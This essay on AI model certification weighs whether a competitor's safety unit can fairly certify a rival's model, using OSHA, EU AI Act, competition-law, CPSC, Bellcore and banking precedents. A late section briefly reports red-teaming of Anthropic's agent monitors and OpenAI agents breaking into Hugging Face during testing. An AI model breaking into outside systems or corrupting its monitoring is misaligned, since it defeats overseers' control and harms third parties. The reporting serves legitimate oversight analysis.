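The case of Curtis-Straus, a laboratory in Massachusetts, tested the rule further. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) recounts that the inspection company Bureau Veritas bought the laboratory in 2005. The majority owner of Bureau Veritas was Wendel, an investment company that was also a large shareholder in Legrand, a manufacturer of electrical products. Legrand never owned the laboratory, and Wendel said nothing to suggest that it wanted biased results.

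Under OSHA's policy at the time, a laboratory had a suspect relationship if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, held more than 2 per cent of it. At one stage, Wendel held about 58 per cent of the laboratory Curtis-Straus and about 11 per cent of the manufacturer Legrand. This was enough to raise a presumption against Curtis-Straus, which then had to produce "clear and convincing evidence" that the relationship created no pressure on its work, or only minor pressure.

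Curtis-Straus argued that Wendel did not manage its daily work, and that a compliance committee, outside auditors and a partly separate board protected its decisions. It said there was no reason to think that board members would organise "a complex international conspiracy" to compromise Curtis-Straus. OSHA was unpersuaded because a parent company that leaves daily matters to a subsidiary still has ultimate control, since it can replace the leadership, change the policies or sell the business. OSHA also doubted that it could check the promised safeguards, because it had neither the staff nor the expertise to follow all of Wendel's holdings and Legrand's products.

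Wendel gradually reduced its stake in Legrand and sold the last of it in 2013. This did not solve the problem, because by then Wendel had interests in other companies whose products might need certification, including a 98.1 per cent stake in a manufacturer of industrial bakery equipment.

OSHA proposed in 2011 to refuse to renew Curtis-Straus's recognition. In April 2014 it renewed the recognition, accepting most of the conditions the laboratory had offered and adding some of its own. It still found that the laboratory was under commercial and financial pressure. In its view, the conditions allowed the laboratory to satisfy a rule requiring complete independence despite that pressure.

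OSHA's policy suggests two kinds of condition: limits on which companies' products a laboratory may certify, and limits on which types of product. OSHA must also be able to audit compliance. Earlier in the case, it had asked how Curtis-Straus would guarantee not to certify products from Legrand or its competitors. OSHA evidently saw that common ownership could make a laboratory too lenient with Legrand and too strict with its rivals.

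Company A would be in a weaker position than Wendel, because Wendel was an investor that could sell its shares in Legrand, while Company A makes the competing product itself. The most natural condition under OSHA's policy would bar Company A's unit from certifying Company B. The unit might then certify software for clients in unrelated markets, which would be useful but is not what Company B wants.

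Almost nine years passed between the Bureau Veritas purchase and OSHA's final decision. The laboratory kept its recognition throughout, because a timely renewal application extends the old recognition until OSHA decides. AI companies could release and replace several generations of models in that time. OSHA has since archived the directive that contained the 2 per cent presumption, so its current policy may differ.

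### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers Company A's situation. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider whose high-risk AI system they assess, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of "any competitors of the provider". Their managers and assessors must also stay out of the design, development, marketing and use of high-risk AI systems. A firewall does not satisfy Article 31, which makes no exception for a shortage of experts.

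The ban is strict but applies to few systems. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that by law need an outside assessment. It also lists high-risk uses, including biometric identification, hiring, education and credit scoring. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider must use a notified body if it has not fully applied the relevant standards, and may choose to use one if it has. For regulated products, the product's usual notified bodies carry out the assessment, and they too must be independent of competitors under Article 31.

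The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, so Company B's model does not need a notified body merely because it is powerful. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to be in that category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If Company B used its model to build a face-recognition system that needed a notified body, Article 31 would prevent Company A's unit from assessing that system but not from red-teaming the underlying model.

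Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer that signs the code must normally have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The criteria for these evaluators do not exclude competitors. An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

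Company A's unit could therefore argue that it qualifies because it is external to Company B, takes no instructions from it and probably has the skills. A regulator could reply that "independent" should mean independent of anyone with a stake in the result, as it does in Article 31. The code leaves the question open, even though it applies to the models that AI companies' safety units know best.

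The code also lets a developer do without external evaluators if it looks for qualified ones early, for example through a public call, and fails to appoint any. It may also do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. When evaluators are scarce, Company B may therefore have no outside test of the model.

### Why a competitor should not hold the gate

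EU competition law gives a more general reason for keeping competitors out of certification. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered such a case in *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991). RTT, Belgium's public telephone operator, ran the network and sold telephones. Belgian law also let it write the technical specifications for telephones and decide which other suppliers' models customers could connect. GB-Inno-BM, a retailer, sold cheaper telephones that RTT had not approved, and RTT sued to make it warn buyers that they were unapproved.

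RTT argued that nobody had shown that it applied the approval rules unfairly, but the Court held that this did not matter. A company that sells telephones and also approves its rivals' telephones can decide at will which products reach the network, which gives it "an obvious advantage over its competitors". The state had broken competition law by extending RTT's monopoly into the market for telephones without an objective justification. The Court concluded that a body independent of the companies selling competing products must write the specifications, check the products and approve them.

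The Court applied similar reasoning to sport in *MOTOE* (2008). Greek law required anyone holding a motorcycle race to get consent from ELPA, the national motoring club. ELPA also organised races, and made money from sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts. MOTOE, a rival non-profit, applied to hold races and never received permission. The Court held that Greece could not give this power to a competing race organiser without subjecting it to "restrictions, obligations and review". The Court again required no proof that ELPA had treated anyone unfairly, and ELPA's non-profit status made no difference.

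Hydrolevel won damages in America only after it had lost its business and proved what individual officials did. Under the European cases, no such proof is needed, because the arrangement is unlawful as soon as a state gives a company both the motive and the power to exclude its rivals. This rule suits AI certification, where deliberate delay is so hard to prove.

The *RTT* judgment requires approval by an independent body, while *MOTOE* rules against an approval power without limits or review. A government could read *MOTOE* as allowing a competitor to give consent under clear criteria, with a right of appeal. But an appeal may come too late. A motorcycle race has a fixed date and an AI launch often depends on timing, so a favourable ruling six months later would help neither applicant much.

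Both cases concern powers that a state granted. They would matter if a European government licensed Company A's unit as a private regulator and made its approval compulsory, especially if Company B could not use another certifier. They would matter much less if Company B freely hired the unit to test a model and could ignore the result. But in its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment, the Court extended the reasoning to FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, whose power to approve rival competitions came from their own rules rather than from a state. The Court required their criteria to be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory. A group of dominant AI developers might have to meet the same requirement if their private certificate had become essential for selling models.

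### Company A's unit under each rule

Most of these rules do not apply to general-purpose AI models. The table treats Company B's model as if it were the kind of product each rule covers, to show what that rule would mean for Company A's unit.

| Rule | Unit inside Company A | Subsidiary controlled by Company A |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | No. It belongs to a legal entity that makes a competing item. | No, unless Company A cannot influence the result. |
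| ISO/IEC 17020, type B (2012 edition) | No. It may serve only its own organisation. | No, for the same reason. |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type C (2012) or non-A (2026) | Yes, with segregated duties and controls on threats to impartiality. | Yes, on the same terms. |
| EU accredited in-house body | No. It may serve only its own undertaking. | No, for the same reason. |
| EU notified body under the 2008 Decision | Almost certainly not. It has no legal personality of its own, and its parent company sells a rival product. | Doubtful. The text does not name competitors but forbids conflicting activities. |
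| OSHA testing laboratory | No, because Company A is itself a manufacturer. | Presumably not. Conditions are possible but would probably exclude Company B. |
| AI Act, Article 31 | No. Notified bodies must be independent of competitors. | No, for the same reason. |
| EU code of practice, external evaluator | Unclear. The criteria do not mention competitors. | Unclear, for the same reason. |
| *RTT* and *MOTOE* | No, if a state makes its approval compulsory without independent control. | No, on the same condition. |

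The rules are most permissive where the result has the least legal force. A customer may choose to accept a type C inspection, and an evaluator under the code reports test results without deciding whether Company B can sell its model. The rules are strict when the result can keep a product off the market, although some US statutes allow manufacturer-owned certifiers if a firewall protects them.

### A flat ban or conditional permission

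A flat ban is easier to enforce than a conditional permission. An official applying Article 31 needs to know who owns the certifier and what else the owner sells. Supervising a conditional permission also requires knowing whether Company A's managers have influenced particular tests, which is much harder to discover. OSHA struggled with this even though electrical equipment has well-established test standards. An agency overseeing AI would have to judge the unit's red teaming as well.

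A ban would also affect where experts work. If AI companies' safety units can sell certification to rivals, independent certifiers have to compete with units whose parent companies already pay for the staff and computing power. A ban would give people more reason to found or finance an independent certifier. It is uncertain how many would leave Company A to do so, since they would lose access to its unreleased models and perhaps much of their pay.

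The case for conditional permission is that new independent certifiers may not appear soon enough. ILAC, writing about inspection in general, says that in some sectors most potential outside inspectors already work with the items they would inspect, and it offers type C as the alternative. It also tells accreditors that type A status does not remove every threat to impartiality. An independent certifier might be less competent than Company A's unit and just as anxious to keep Company B as a customer. The public may well be better off with a competitor's careful test than with no outside test.

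However, a certifier can use Company A's scarce people and tools without giving Company A the decision, which weakens the argument from scarcity. As OSHA's 1995 interpretation suggests, an independent certifier could commission a test from Company A's unit, examine the evidence and reach its own verdict. It could repeat part of the work, ask a second developer's unit to run the same test, or invite Company B to challenge the result. The certifier would keep control of the timing and the pass mark.

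This division of labour doesn't remove the conflict. Red teamers choose which attacks to try and when to stop, so a biased tester can influence the verdict even if someone else makes the decision. A certifier that cannot design such tests may also struggle to recognise a bad one. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) applies impartiality rules to services that an inspection body buys from outside. Company A's staff would also still see Company B's secrets. Even so, a certifier with a few good specialists could probably check another team's work long before it could do all the work itself.

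The condition of permission that would most reduce the conflict of interest is a bar on certifying direct competitors. But in AI, the companies that most need rare expertise in testing frontier models are other frontier developers, so the bar would exclude the clients whose needs justified the permission. A government that relaxed the bar would have to accept the conflict openly, for a time, because it had no better option.

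If Company B cannot sell its model without approval, the law should therefore keep Company A's unit out of the decision altogether, as Article 31 does. Company B cannot walk away from an unfair certifier, and a court is unlikely to repair the damage in time. If Company B is only choosing an additional evaluator, there is less reason to forbid it from hiring a competitor it trusts.

A government might also let a competitor supply evidence for a compulsory decision, but only after an open search has failed to find a qualified independent body. The permission should cover a particular kind of test, and the test report should state that a competitor carried it out. The permission should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that Company A's unit has to show again that no independent body can do the work. Otherwise, the unit could keep citing a temporary shortage indefinitely, particularly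 if the permission made it harder for independent certifiers to find customers.

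## Firewalls between the parent company and the unit

Some US laws let a manufacturer own the laboratory that tests its products, or let one company both make equipment and certify its rivals' equipment, as long as a firewall separates the two activities. "Firewall" can mean several rules that deal with different conflicts of interest, so a company that says it has a firewall may have adopted only some of them.

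### The parts of a firewall

Information barriers are the most familiar part of a firewall, and they address unequal access to information. Company A's unit keeps Company B's files on systems that the rest of Company A cannot open, and its staff may not discuss Company B's model with colleagues outside the unit. The barriers work much better if the unit also has its own staff and premises, because an engineer who tests Company B's model and then improves Company A's will still remember what she learned.

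Separate accounts show how much the unit earns from each client and how much it receives from Company A. An outsider can use them to judge how heavily the unit depends on Company B's fees, or whether Company A is covering the unit's losses so that the unit can undercut independent certifiers. The accounts don't themselves reduce this dependence.

A rule against instructions guards against impaired objectivity by barring Company A's managers from telling the unit which attacks to try, what to conclude or when to report. But managers who can promote, pay and dismiss the head of the unit rarely need to give instructions, because she can guess what they want. A serious firewall therefore also limits their power over her appointment, pay and removal.

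Recusal means that someone with a conflict steps aside from a particular case. It works for self-review, because a tester who advised Company B on its safeguards can leave the examination to a colleague. It can also reduce bias in the requirements if the people who built Company A's safeguards don't help write them. It cannot remove the conflict created by Company A's stake in the verdict, because any replacement also works for Company A.

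Logs record who opened a file, who contacted the unit, and when each stage of a test began and ended. If Company B complains about a three-week delay, an investigator might find from the logs that its model waited 16 days for a specialist who was busy with work for Company A. Logs are less useful for finding out why the head of the unit wanted another round of red teaming.

Staff also need a way to report pressure to someone outside Company A's management. Their reports can expose a manager's threats, but not a bias the staff haven't noticed in themselves.

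### Toy laboratories that belong to toy makers

Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, companies must send samples of children's products to a third-party laboratory before they import or distribute them in the United States. The manufacturer normally may not own, manage or control that laboratory. The U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* contains an exception for "firewalled" laboratories. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency in charge, may accept a manufacturer's own laboratory if it finds, by formal order, that:

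- accepting the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as the manufacturer's use of an independent one;
- the laboratory has procedures to protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or any other interested party;
- the procedures ensure that the CPSC hears immediately of any attempt to hide results or exert undue influence;
- people can report allegations of undue influence to the CPSC in confidence.

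The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) defines undue influence as commercial, financial or other pressure that compromises a laboratory's testing or results. A laboratory needs a firewall if a manufacturer owns at least 10 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. For example, a toy maker that owns half of a holding company with a 30 per cent stake in a laboratory has an indirect stake of 15 per cent, which is over the limit. A laboratory also needs a firewall if it and the manufacturer have the same parent company, or if the manufacturer has the power to hire, dismiss or set the pay of the laboratory's staff, even if it never uses that power.

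Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed that a manufacturer should count as controlling a laboratory if it could appoint most of the laboratory's board, but under the final rule the power to appoint any member is enough. In the Commission's *Record of Commission Action* (2013), Commissioner Nancy Nord objected that nobody had shown that manufacturers were using single appointees to manipulate laboratories. Commissioner Robert Adler replied that a laboratory is not independent of a customer that can force it to accept a director, however persuasive that director is. Adler's argument is the better one here, since the rule lets the laboratory keep operating in a category that needs closer review.

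The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?* requires a laboratory applying for firewalled status to submit its policies on undue influence, proof that staff train on them every year, and charts that name everyone in the laboratory and show where it sits in the wider company. The laboratory must also list each employee who reports to someone outside it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Undue influence*, manufacturers must write a policy against pressuring laboratories and train the appropriate staff, who sign a statement that they took part. These documents would help an investigator prove that a manager knew the rules, but the manufacturer can still dismiss the head of the laboratory.

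If a manufacturer exerts undue influence on its laboratory, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can withdraw its acceptance of the laboratory, temporarily or permanently, after giving notice and investigating. It must consider whether anyone was hurt or at risk, whether the failure was isolated, and when the laboratory began to correct it. The CPSC considers that any undue influence casts doubt on all of a laboratory's results. The risk of losing acceptance is a strong deterrent for a manufacturer that relies on its laboratory every day, provided someone reports the pressure.

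### How Mattel's laboratories won approval

Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, was the first company to benefit from the exception. In 2007, Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six lead-related recalls covering more than 2 million toys. Claims Journal (2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for the firewall provision while Congress was considering the bill, and that it spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. In June 2009, Mattel agreed to pay a $2.3 million civil penalty for violating the ban on lead paint.

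The following month, CPSC staff recommended that the commissioners accept seven Mattel laboratories, two in Mexico, two in China and one each in Malaysia, Indonesia and California. The voting papers, *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*, circulated by Ewell (2009), describe how four senior staff members first compared each application with the criteria on their own and then met to discuss their reasons. They read training materials and attendance records, as well as the laboratories' manuals, organisation charts and accreditation certificates, and were unanimous on all seven applications.

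The staff recommended against two of the tests Mattel wanted to run, one for lead in jewellery at the Tijuana laboratory and one for small parts at the Californian laboratory. Sometimes a laboratory met the firewall conditions but its accreditation papers did not properly name the test. The staff also asked for their own authority to approve further tests at these laboratories, because a new kind of test would not normally affect the firewall.

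The papers don't mention laboratory visits or staff interviews as part of this review. The CPSC relied partly on outside accreditors, who re-examine laboratories at least every two years and whose standard requires arrangements to keep staff free from commercial pressure. An accreditor or official can easily check that a company has such arrangements, but it is much harder to tell from a manual whether a laboratory manager in Dongguan would report her own employer to a US agency.

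The commissioners approved the laboratories 3–0. They issued no press release, and the vote did not appear on the CPSC's web pages about the new law. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, told Claims Journal that it was ironic to favour a company that had been a main source of the problem, and that smaller companies would have to pay outside laboratories. Mattel replied that it had qualified people working "feet away from our production lines", so it could do more testing than any other toy company.

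Mattel's closeness to its factories made frequent testing practical, but it also made it easier for the factories to apply pressure. The closeness of Company A's safety unit to the company's developers has the same two effects.

*Mattel can use own labs for safety tests* (Kerr, 2010) reports that the commissioners of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) unanimously accepted two more of Mattel's laboratories in April 2010. Other manufacturers also used the exception. The CPSC's *CPSC Recognizes Four Product Testing Laboratories* lists two laboratories belonging to Mattel, one to MeadWestvaco and one to a Chinese printing company. As of September 2009, Mattel had had no lead recalls since 2007. That record is encouraging about its toys but provides little evidence about the firewall, because the CPSC had accepted the earlier laboratories only weeks before.

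### A firewall that does not cover rivals

The 2008 Act's firewall is meant to stop a laboratory from being lenient with its owner's products, and was not designed for a laboratory that judges its owner's competitors. The Consumer Product Safety Commission explained in 2013 that firewalled status matters only for the manufacturer that owns, manages or controls the laboratory. For any other manufacturer, the laboratory counts as independent. If AI models came under these rules, Company A's unit would need a firewall to test Company A's model but not to test Company B's.

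The risk is limited for toys because paint may contain no more than 0.009 per cent lead by weight, and a toy maker that distrusts a result can send an identical toy to another laboratory. The CPSC could also act if Mattel pressed its laboratory to fail a rival's toy, because the statute lets it withdraw acceptance of a laboratory when any manufacturer has exerted undue influence. But the rival would first have to discover the pressure. Company B would find that difficult, and it might not have a second laboratory to use.

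Another agency has borrowed the formula for audits that depend more on judgement. Under *15 C.F.R. § 1110.502*, an organisation with access to a restricted government file of death records may use a firewalled auditor to check its information security if the auditor gives equal or greater assurance than an independent one and has procedures against undue influence. Equal assurance is hard to establish here. An official can compare two laboratories' measurements of the same paint, but two security auditors, like two red teams, may report different findings simply because they looked for different weaknesses.

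### Bellcore and the telephone equipment makers

Section 273 of the US Communications Act comes much closer to the arrangement between Company A and Company B. It grew out of the break-up of AT&T. Before the break-up, according to the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Act of 1990* (1990), AT&T's 22 local companies served 80 per cent of the population, its subsidiary Western Electric made almost all the network's equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. An antitrust settlement in 1982 separated the local companies from AT&T and barred them from making equipment. A telephone company that both bought and made equipment would have had an obvious reason to favour its own.

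The local companies, regrouped into seven regional firms, jointly owned a research organisation called Bellcore (Bell Communications Research), which wrote technical requirements for network equipment and tested manufacturers' products against them. Congress considered several bills to replace the settlement, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 3626* (1993), before it passed section 273 in 1996. The new law gave the Bell companies a way back into manufacturing, so Bellcore's owners could now compete with the firms whose equipment it tested. Bellcore itself might also want to make equipment.

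Section 273 barred Bellcore from manufacturing for as long as it remained an affiliate of more than one of the separate Bell companies. A combined 5 per cent of its voting shares was enough to make it one. The Bell companies sold Bellcore in 1997, but the section also covers other firms that certify telephone equipment made by companies outside their own group:

- A firm that certifies a class of equipment, or did so in the previous 18 months, may make that class only through a separate affiliate.
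- The affiliate must have its own accounts, premises and employees, and may not manufacture jointly with the certifier.
- The certifier may not favour its affiliate when it sets standards or certifies products.
- It may not give the affiliate an outside manufacturer's confidential information without the owner's written permission.
- Employees who certify equipment may not also help the affiliate to sell or market it.
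- The certifier must use published criteria that others can audit, and accepted industry test methods where they apply.

A separate, wider rule forbids a certifier from releasing confidential information or using it for any purpose the owner has not authorised in writing. The rule still applies after the firm stops certifying, which is sensible because the information may still be valuable.

Publishing the criteria matters as much as separating the unit from its parent. If Company A's unit must publish in advance what it will test and what counts as a pass, it has less room to invent a new requirement when it evaluates Company B. But AI red teamers cannot publish every attack they plan to use, since the developer could then train its model to resist only those attacks. The unit could publish its pass mark and general method, and deposit the detailed attacks with an independent body before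 it sees the model.

The section also sets up a quick way to settle disputes over industry-wide standards. If a certifier and the companies funding a standard cannot agree on their own process for resolving disputes, a funding company can use one set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. That process must allow the dispute to be resolved within 30 days of filing. A company may face a penalty for causing delay with a frivolous dispute. The process does not cover a refusal to certify a particular product, and Company B would need an equally fast one for such refusals.

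The rules on separate affiliates, discrimination and published criteria stop applying to a class of equipment once the FCC finds that customers have commercially viable alternatives. Congress evidently thought that a manufacturer needed less protection from an unfair certifier if it could use another one. The wider rule on confidential information has no such end date. This distinction is right, because switching certifiers would not undo a leak of Company B's secrets.

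The two statutes cover quite different parts of a firewall:

| Part of the firewall | 2008 Act and its regulations | Section 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | No specific rule against passing a client's secrets to the owner | Yes, with a ban on unauthorised use that outlasts certification |
| Separate staff and premises | Not required, but the laboratory must show who reports to whom | Required for the manufacturing affiliate |
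| Separate accounts | Not required | Required |
| No pressure from the owner | Yes, through procedures against undue influence | No direct rule, but the certifier may not favour its affiliate |
| Protection for the head of the unit | None. The owner may still hire and dismiss staff | None |
| Recusal | No specific rule | Certification staff may not join in sales or marketing |
| Records | Test and training records | Auditable criteria |
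| Reporting pressure | Immediate and confidential reports to the CPSC | No route for staff |

A safety unit that sold certification to competitors would need most of both columns, and protection for its head as well.

### Do information barriers hold?

Some of the best evidence on whether firewalls work comes from banks, because financial markets have detailed records. A bank's lenders learn confidential facts about borrowers that its traders or fund managers could profit from, so banks are supposed to keep the two groups apart. Researchers can check whether the traders and fund managers act as if they knew what the lenders know.

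Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates*, matched American mutual funds with banks in the same financial groups. The funds bought more shares in companies that had borrowed from their affiliated banks, and these purchases performed well. Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, used companies' filings on loan renegotiations to identify investment managers who had taken part in them. When these managers later traded shares in the same companies, their trades beat other managers' by about 5.4 per cent a year.

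*Know Your Customer*, by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, combines German supervisors' records of individual trades with the national register of loans. Banks tended to buy a borrower's shares in the two weeks before good news and sell before bad news, then unwind the position soon afterwards. They did this even before unscheduled announcements, which a good analyst would struggle to time from public information, though they might predict the contents of a scheduled earnings report.

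None of these studies documented a lender passing a tip to a trader. Some of the funds may have understood the borrowers better, although Haselmann and his co-authors tested whether expertise in an industry or company explained the pattern and concluded that it did not. Some of the firms may also have had weak barriers. Together, the studies suggest that information leaks through ordinary barriers in finance often enough to affect trading, but they do not show how well the strictest barriers work.

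Leaks from Company A's safety unit would be harder to detect. Suppose the unit learns that Company B spent six months on a training method that failed, and Company A then quietly drops its own plans to try it. There would be no record of a trade, and Company A could say that its researchers changed their minds. Even a vague remark such as "I wouldn't bother with that" could save Company A a lot of money.

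Proxy advisers, which tell investors how to vote at company meetings, provide evidence about biased judgement. The largest, ISS, also sells consulting to companies whose proposals it assesses, though it says that it keeps this business apart from its voting research. Li (2018), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, found that when a newer adviser, Glass Lewis, began to cover companies that ISS already covered, the competition reduced ISS's favouritism towards management. The separation evidently had not removed all the bias. But Li studied leniency towards customers, so his result cannot show how an adviser would treat a rival. A market with few AI certifiers may also lack the competition that reduced ISS's bias.

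### Why procurement officials distrust firewalls

US procurement decisions are fairly consistent with this evidence. Under them, a firewall is often an acceptable remedy for unequal access to information, but seldom for impaired objectivity.

Unequal access to information does harm only if the information reaches people who can use it. If a consulting firm's evaluators see a competitor's prices but the colleagues writing the firm's own bid never learn them, the competitor has lost nothing. An agency can ask for separate teams, locked files and signed commitments, and check at least some of these.

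An evaluator's objectivity can be impaired without any exchange of information. In the military health insurance case, Lewin-VHI's evaluators could have never spoken to their sister company and still known that it stood to gain a subcontract. Likewise, the staff of Company A's unit know who owns the unit and what that owner sells, so even a perfect information barrier would not change their reason to be biased.

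The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for government purchasing, has long addressed almost the same situation as Company A's. It says that a contractor should not evaluate its own offers or a competitor's without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity. Agencies have sometimes had the conflicted task given to a subcontractor with no stake in the result, with a firewall to stop the main contractor from interfering. The firewall helps there because the subcontractor it protects was already disinterested. For Company A, the equivalent would be to have an outside certifier, rather than its own unit, examine the model from its rival, Company B.

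Another barrier could hide the client from the tester. An independent certifier could remove the names from several models, including one of Company A's, and give Company A's unit access to them all through the same interface. A tester who doesn't know which model belongs to a rival cannot easily favour or punish it. This might work for a standard set of questions, but it would work less well for long red-teaming sessions, because experienced testers may recognise a model from its style and there are few unreleased frontier models to choose from.

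### Protecting the unit from the chief executive

Even if nothing can remove Company A's stake, a firewall can make it harder for the chief executive to act on it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests treating AI companies' safety teams somewhat like independent government agencies. His main example is the US Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest from securities it owns. These protections limit a president's ability to force an economic boom before an election.

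Caputo contrasts this with OpenAI's arrangements in 2024. A preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect the team or the group from removal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on people the chief executive had chosen to keep it informed.

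He proposes that the company require board ratification of appointments, protect members from removal, and set aside safety funding that does not depend on its continued growth. These protections would need some changes for a unit that certifies competitors.

Appointing or dismissing the unit's head should require the consent of someone outside Company A, such as an accreditor or a trustee with no financial interest in AI companies. Approval by Company A's board would be a weaker safeguard, because a director may sincerely want Company A's own models to be safe and still be pleased if Company B's model is late. The head's term should last well beyond a single model launch. She should be dismissed for incompetence or misconduct, but only after Company A has stated its reasons in writing and the outsider has agreed.

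Pay is harder to deal with because employees of AI companies often hold shares. Suppose the head of the unit has $5 million in Company A shares, and a delay to Company B's model would raise their value by 1 per cent. She would gain $50,000 from the delay without anyone offering her a bonus. Company A could pay the unit's staff in cash and require them to sell their shares. It would then have to offer a lot more cash, or accept that some of its best testers would move to other jobs in the company to keep their shares.

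The unit also needs guaranteed computing power. A chief executive who cannot cut its budget could still move its tests to the back of the queue, and a model that takes four days to test would then take three weeks. Company A should reserve a fixed amount of computing for the unit in advance and log whether the unit receives it. Specialists who hope to return to product teams would also have an incentive to make decisions that help their careers at Company A. A rule against moving back for a year or two would weaken that incentive, but it would also make jobs in the unit less attractive.

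Formal protections can fail when people fight over control of the company. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, and new directors eventually replaced the board. Caputo reports that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers left afterward. He accepts that internal institutions may not be enough and that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

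The comparison with independent agencies is also weaker for certification than for Caputo's purpose, because the Federal Reserve has no parent company that competes with the banks it supervises. Its protections insulate it from a president who may want something different from what the public needs. Company A's unit could have all of those protections and still be owned by a competitor of Company B.

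Company A's chief executive might also reasonably question why the company should own the unit. The company would be paying for a unit it could not direct, whose staff could not help with its products and whose certificates might help its competitors.

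## Confidentiality and data protection

What Company A's safety unit is certifying determines how much of Company B's confidential information it must see. Certifying that a model refuses certain dangerous requests requires less of this information than certifying that Company B manages all its risks well.

| Material | Why a certifier might need it | What Company A could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | To look for hidden abilities by studying or retraining the model | The whole product, to copy or build on |
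| Training methods and data | To trace a fault to its source and judge whether a fix will last | Shortcuts, and knowledge of which experiments failed |
| Unreleased capabilities | To test for dangers before launch | Time to match the next product or launch first |
| Safety test results | To check Company B's claims and find gaps in its testing | Weak points to mention to Company B's customers |
| Incident records | To see whether safeguards work in practice | Free lessons from Company B's mistakes, and material to embarrass it |
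| User conversations | To see how people really use and misuse the model | Training data, and the needs and identities of Company B's customers |

The weights are the most valuable item, but a tester can use them without taking a copy. Training methods are harder to protect because someone who learns a good idea can pass it on in one sentence. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Company A, unlike most auditors, has the resources to do so.

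### What limited access misses

With black-box access, a tester sends requests to the model and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to words it did not choose. White-box access lets the tester retrain the model and examine its internal workings. Testers may also get documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

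Black-box testing can find a failure but cannot rule one out. If the unit sends 3,000 random requests and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that receives 10 million similar requests a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

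*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains how deeper access to a model helps testers. They can calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether harmful abilities return, which matters if someone might steal the weights. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if testers worry that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users, finding nothing inside the model that distinguishes the two groups is stronger evidence against this than many even-handed answers. The paper acknowledges that the tools for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

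Some risks lie outside the model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a later investigation at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. For that investigation, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

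Time with the model also matters, because evaluators who have more of it can repeat and correct their tests, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

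### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanied the launch, proposed four levels of assurance that link an auditor's access to the confidence its conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
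|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with control over safety filters, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
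| 3 (high) | Years | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and his co-authors call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. They do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

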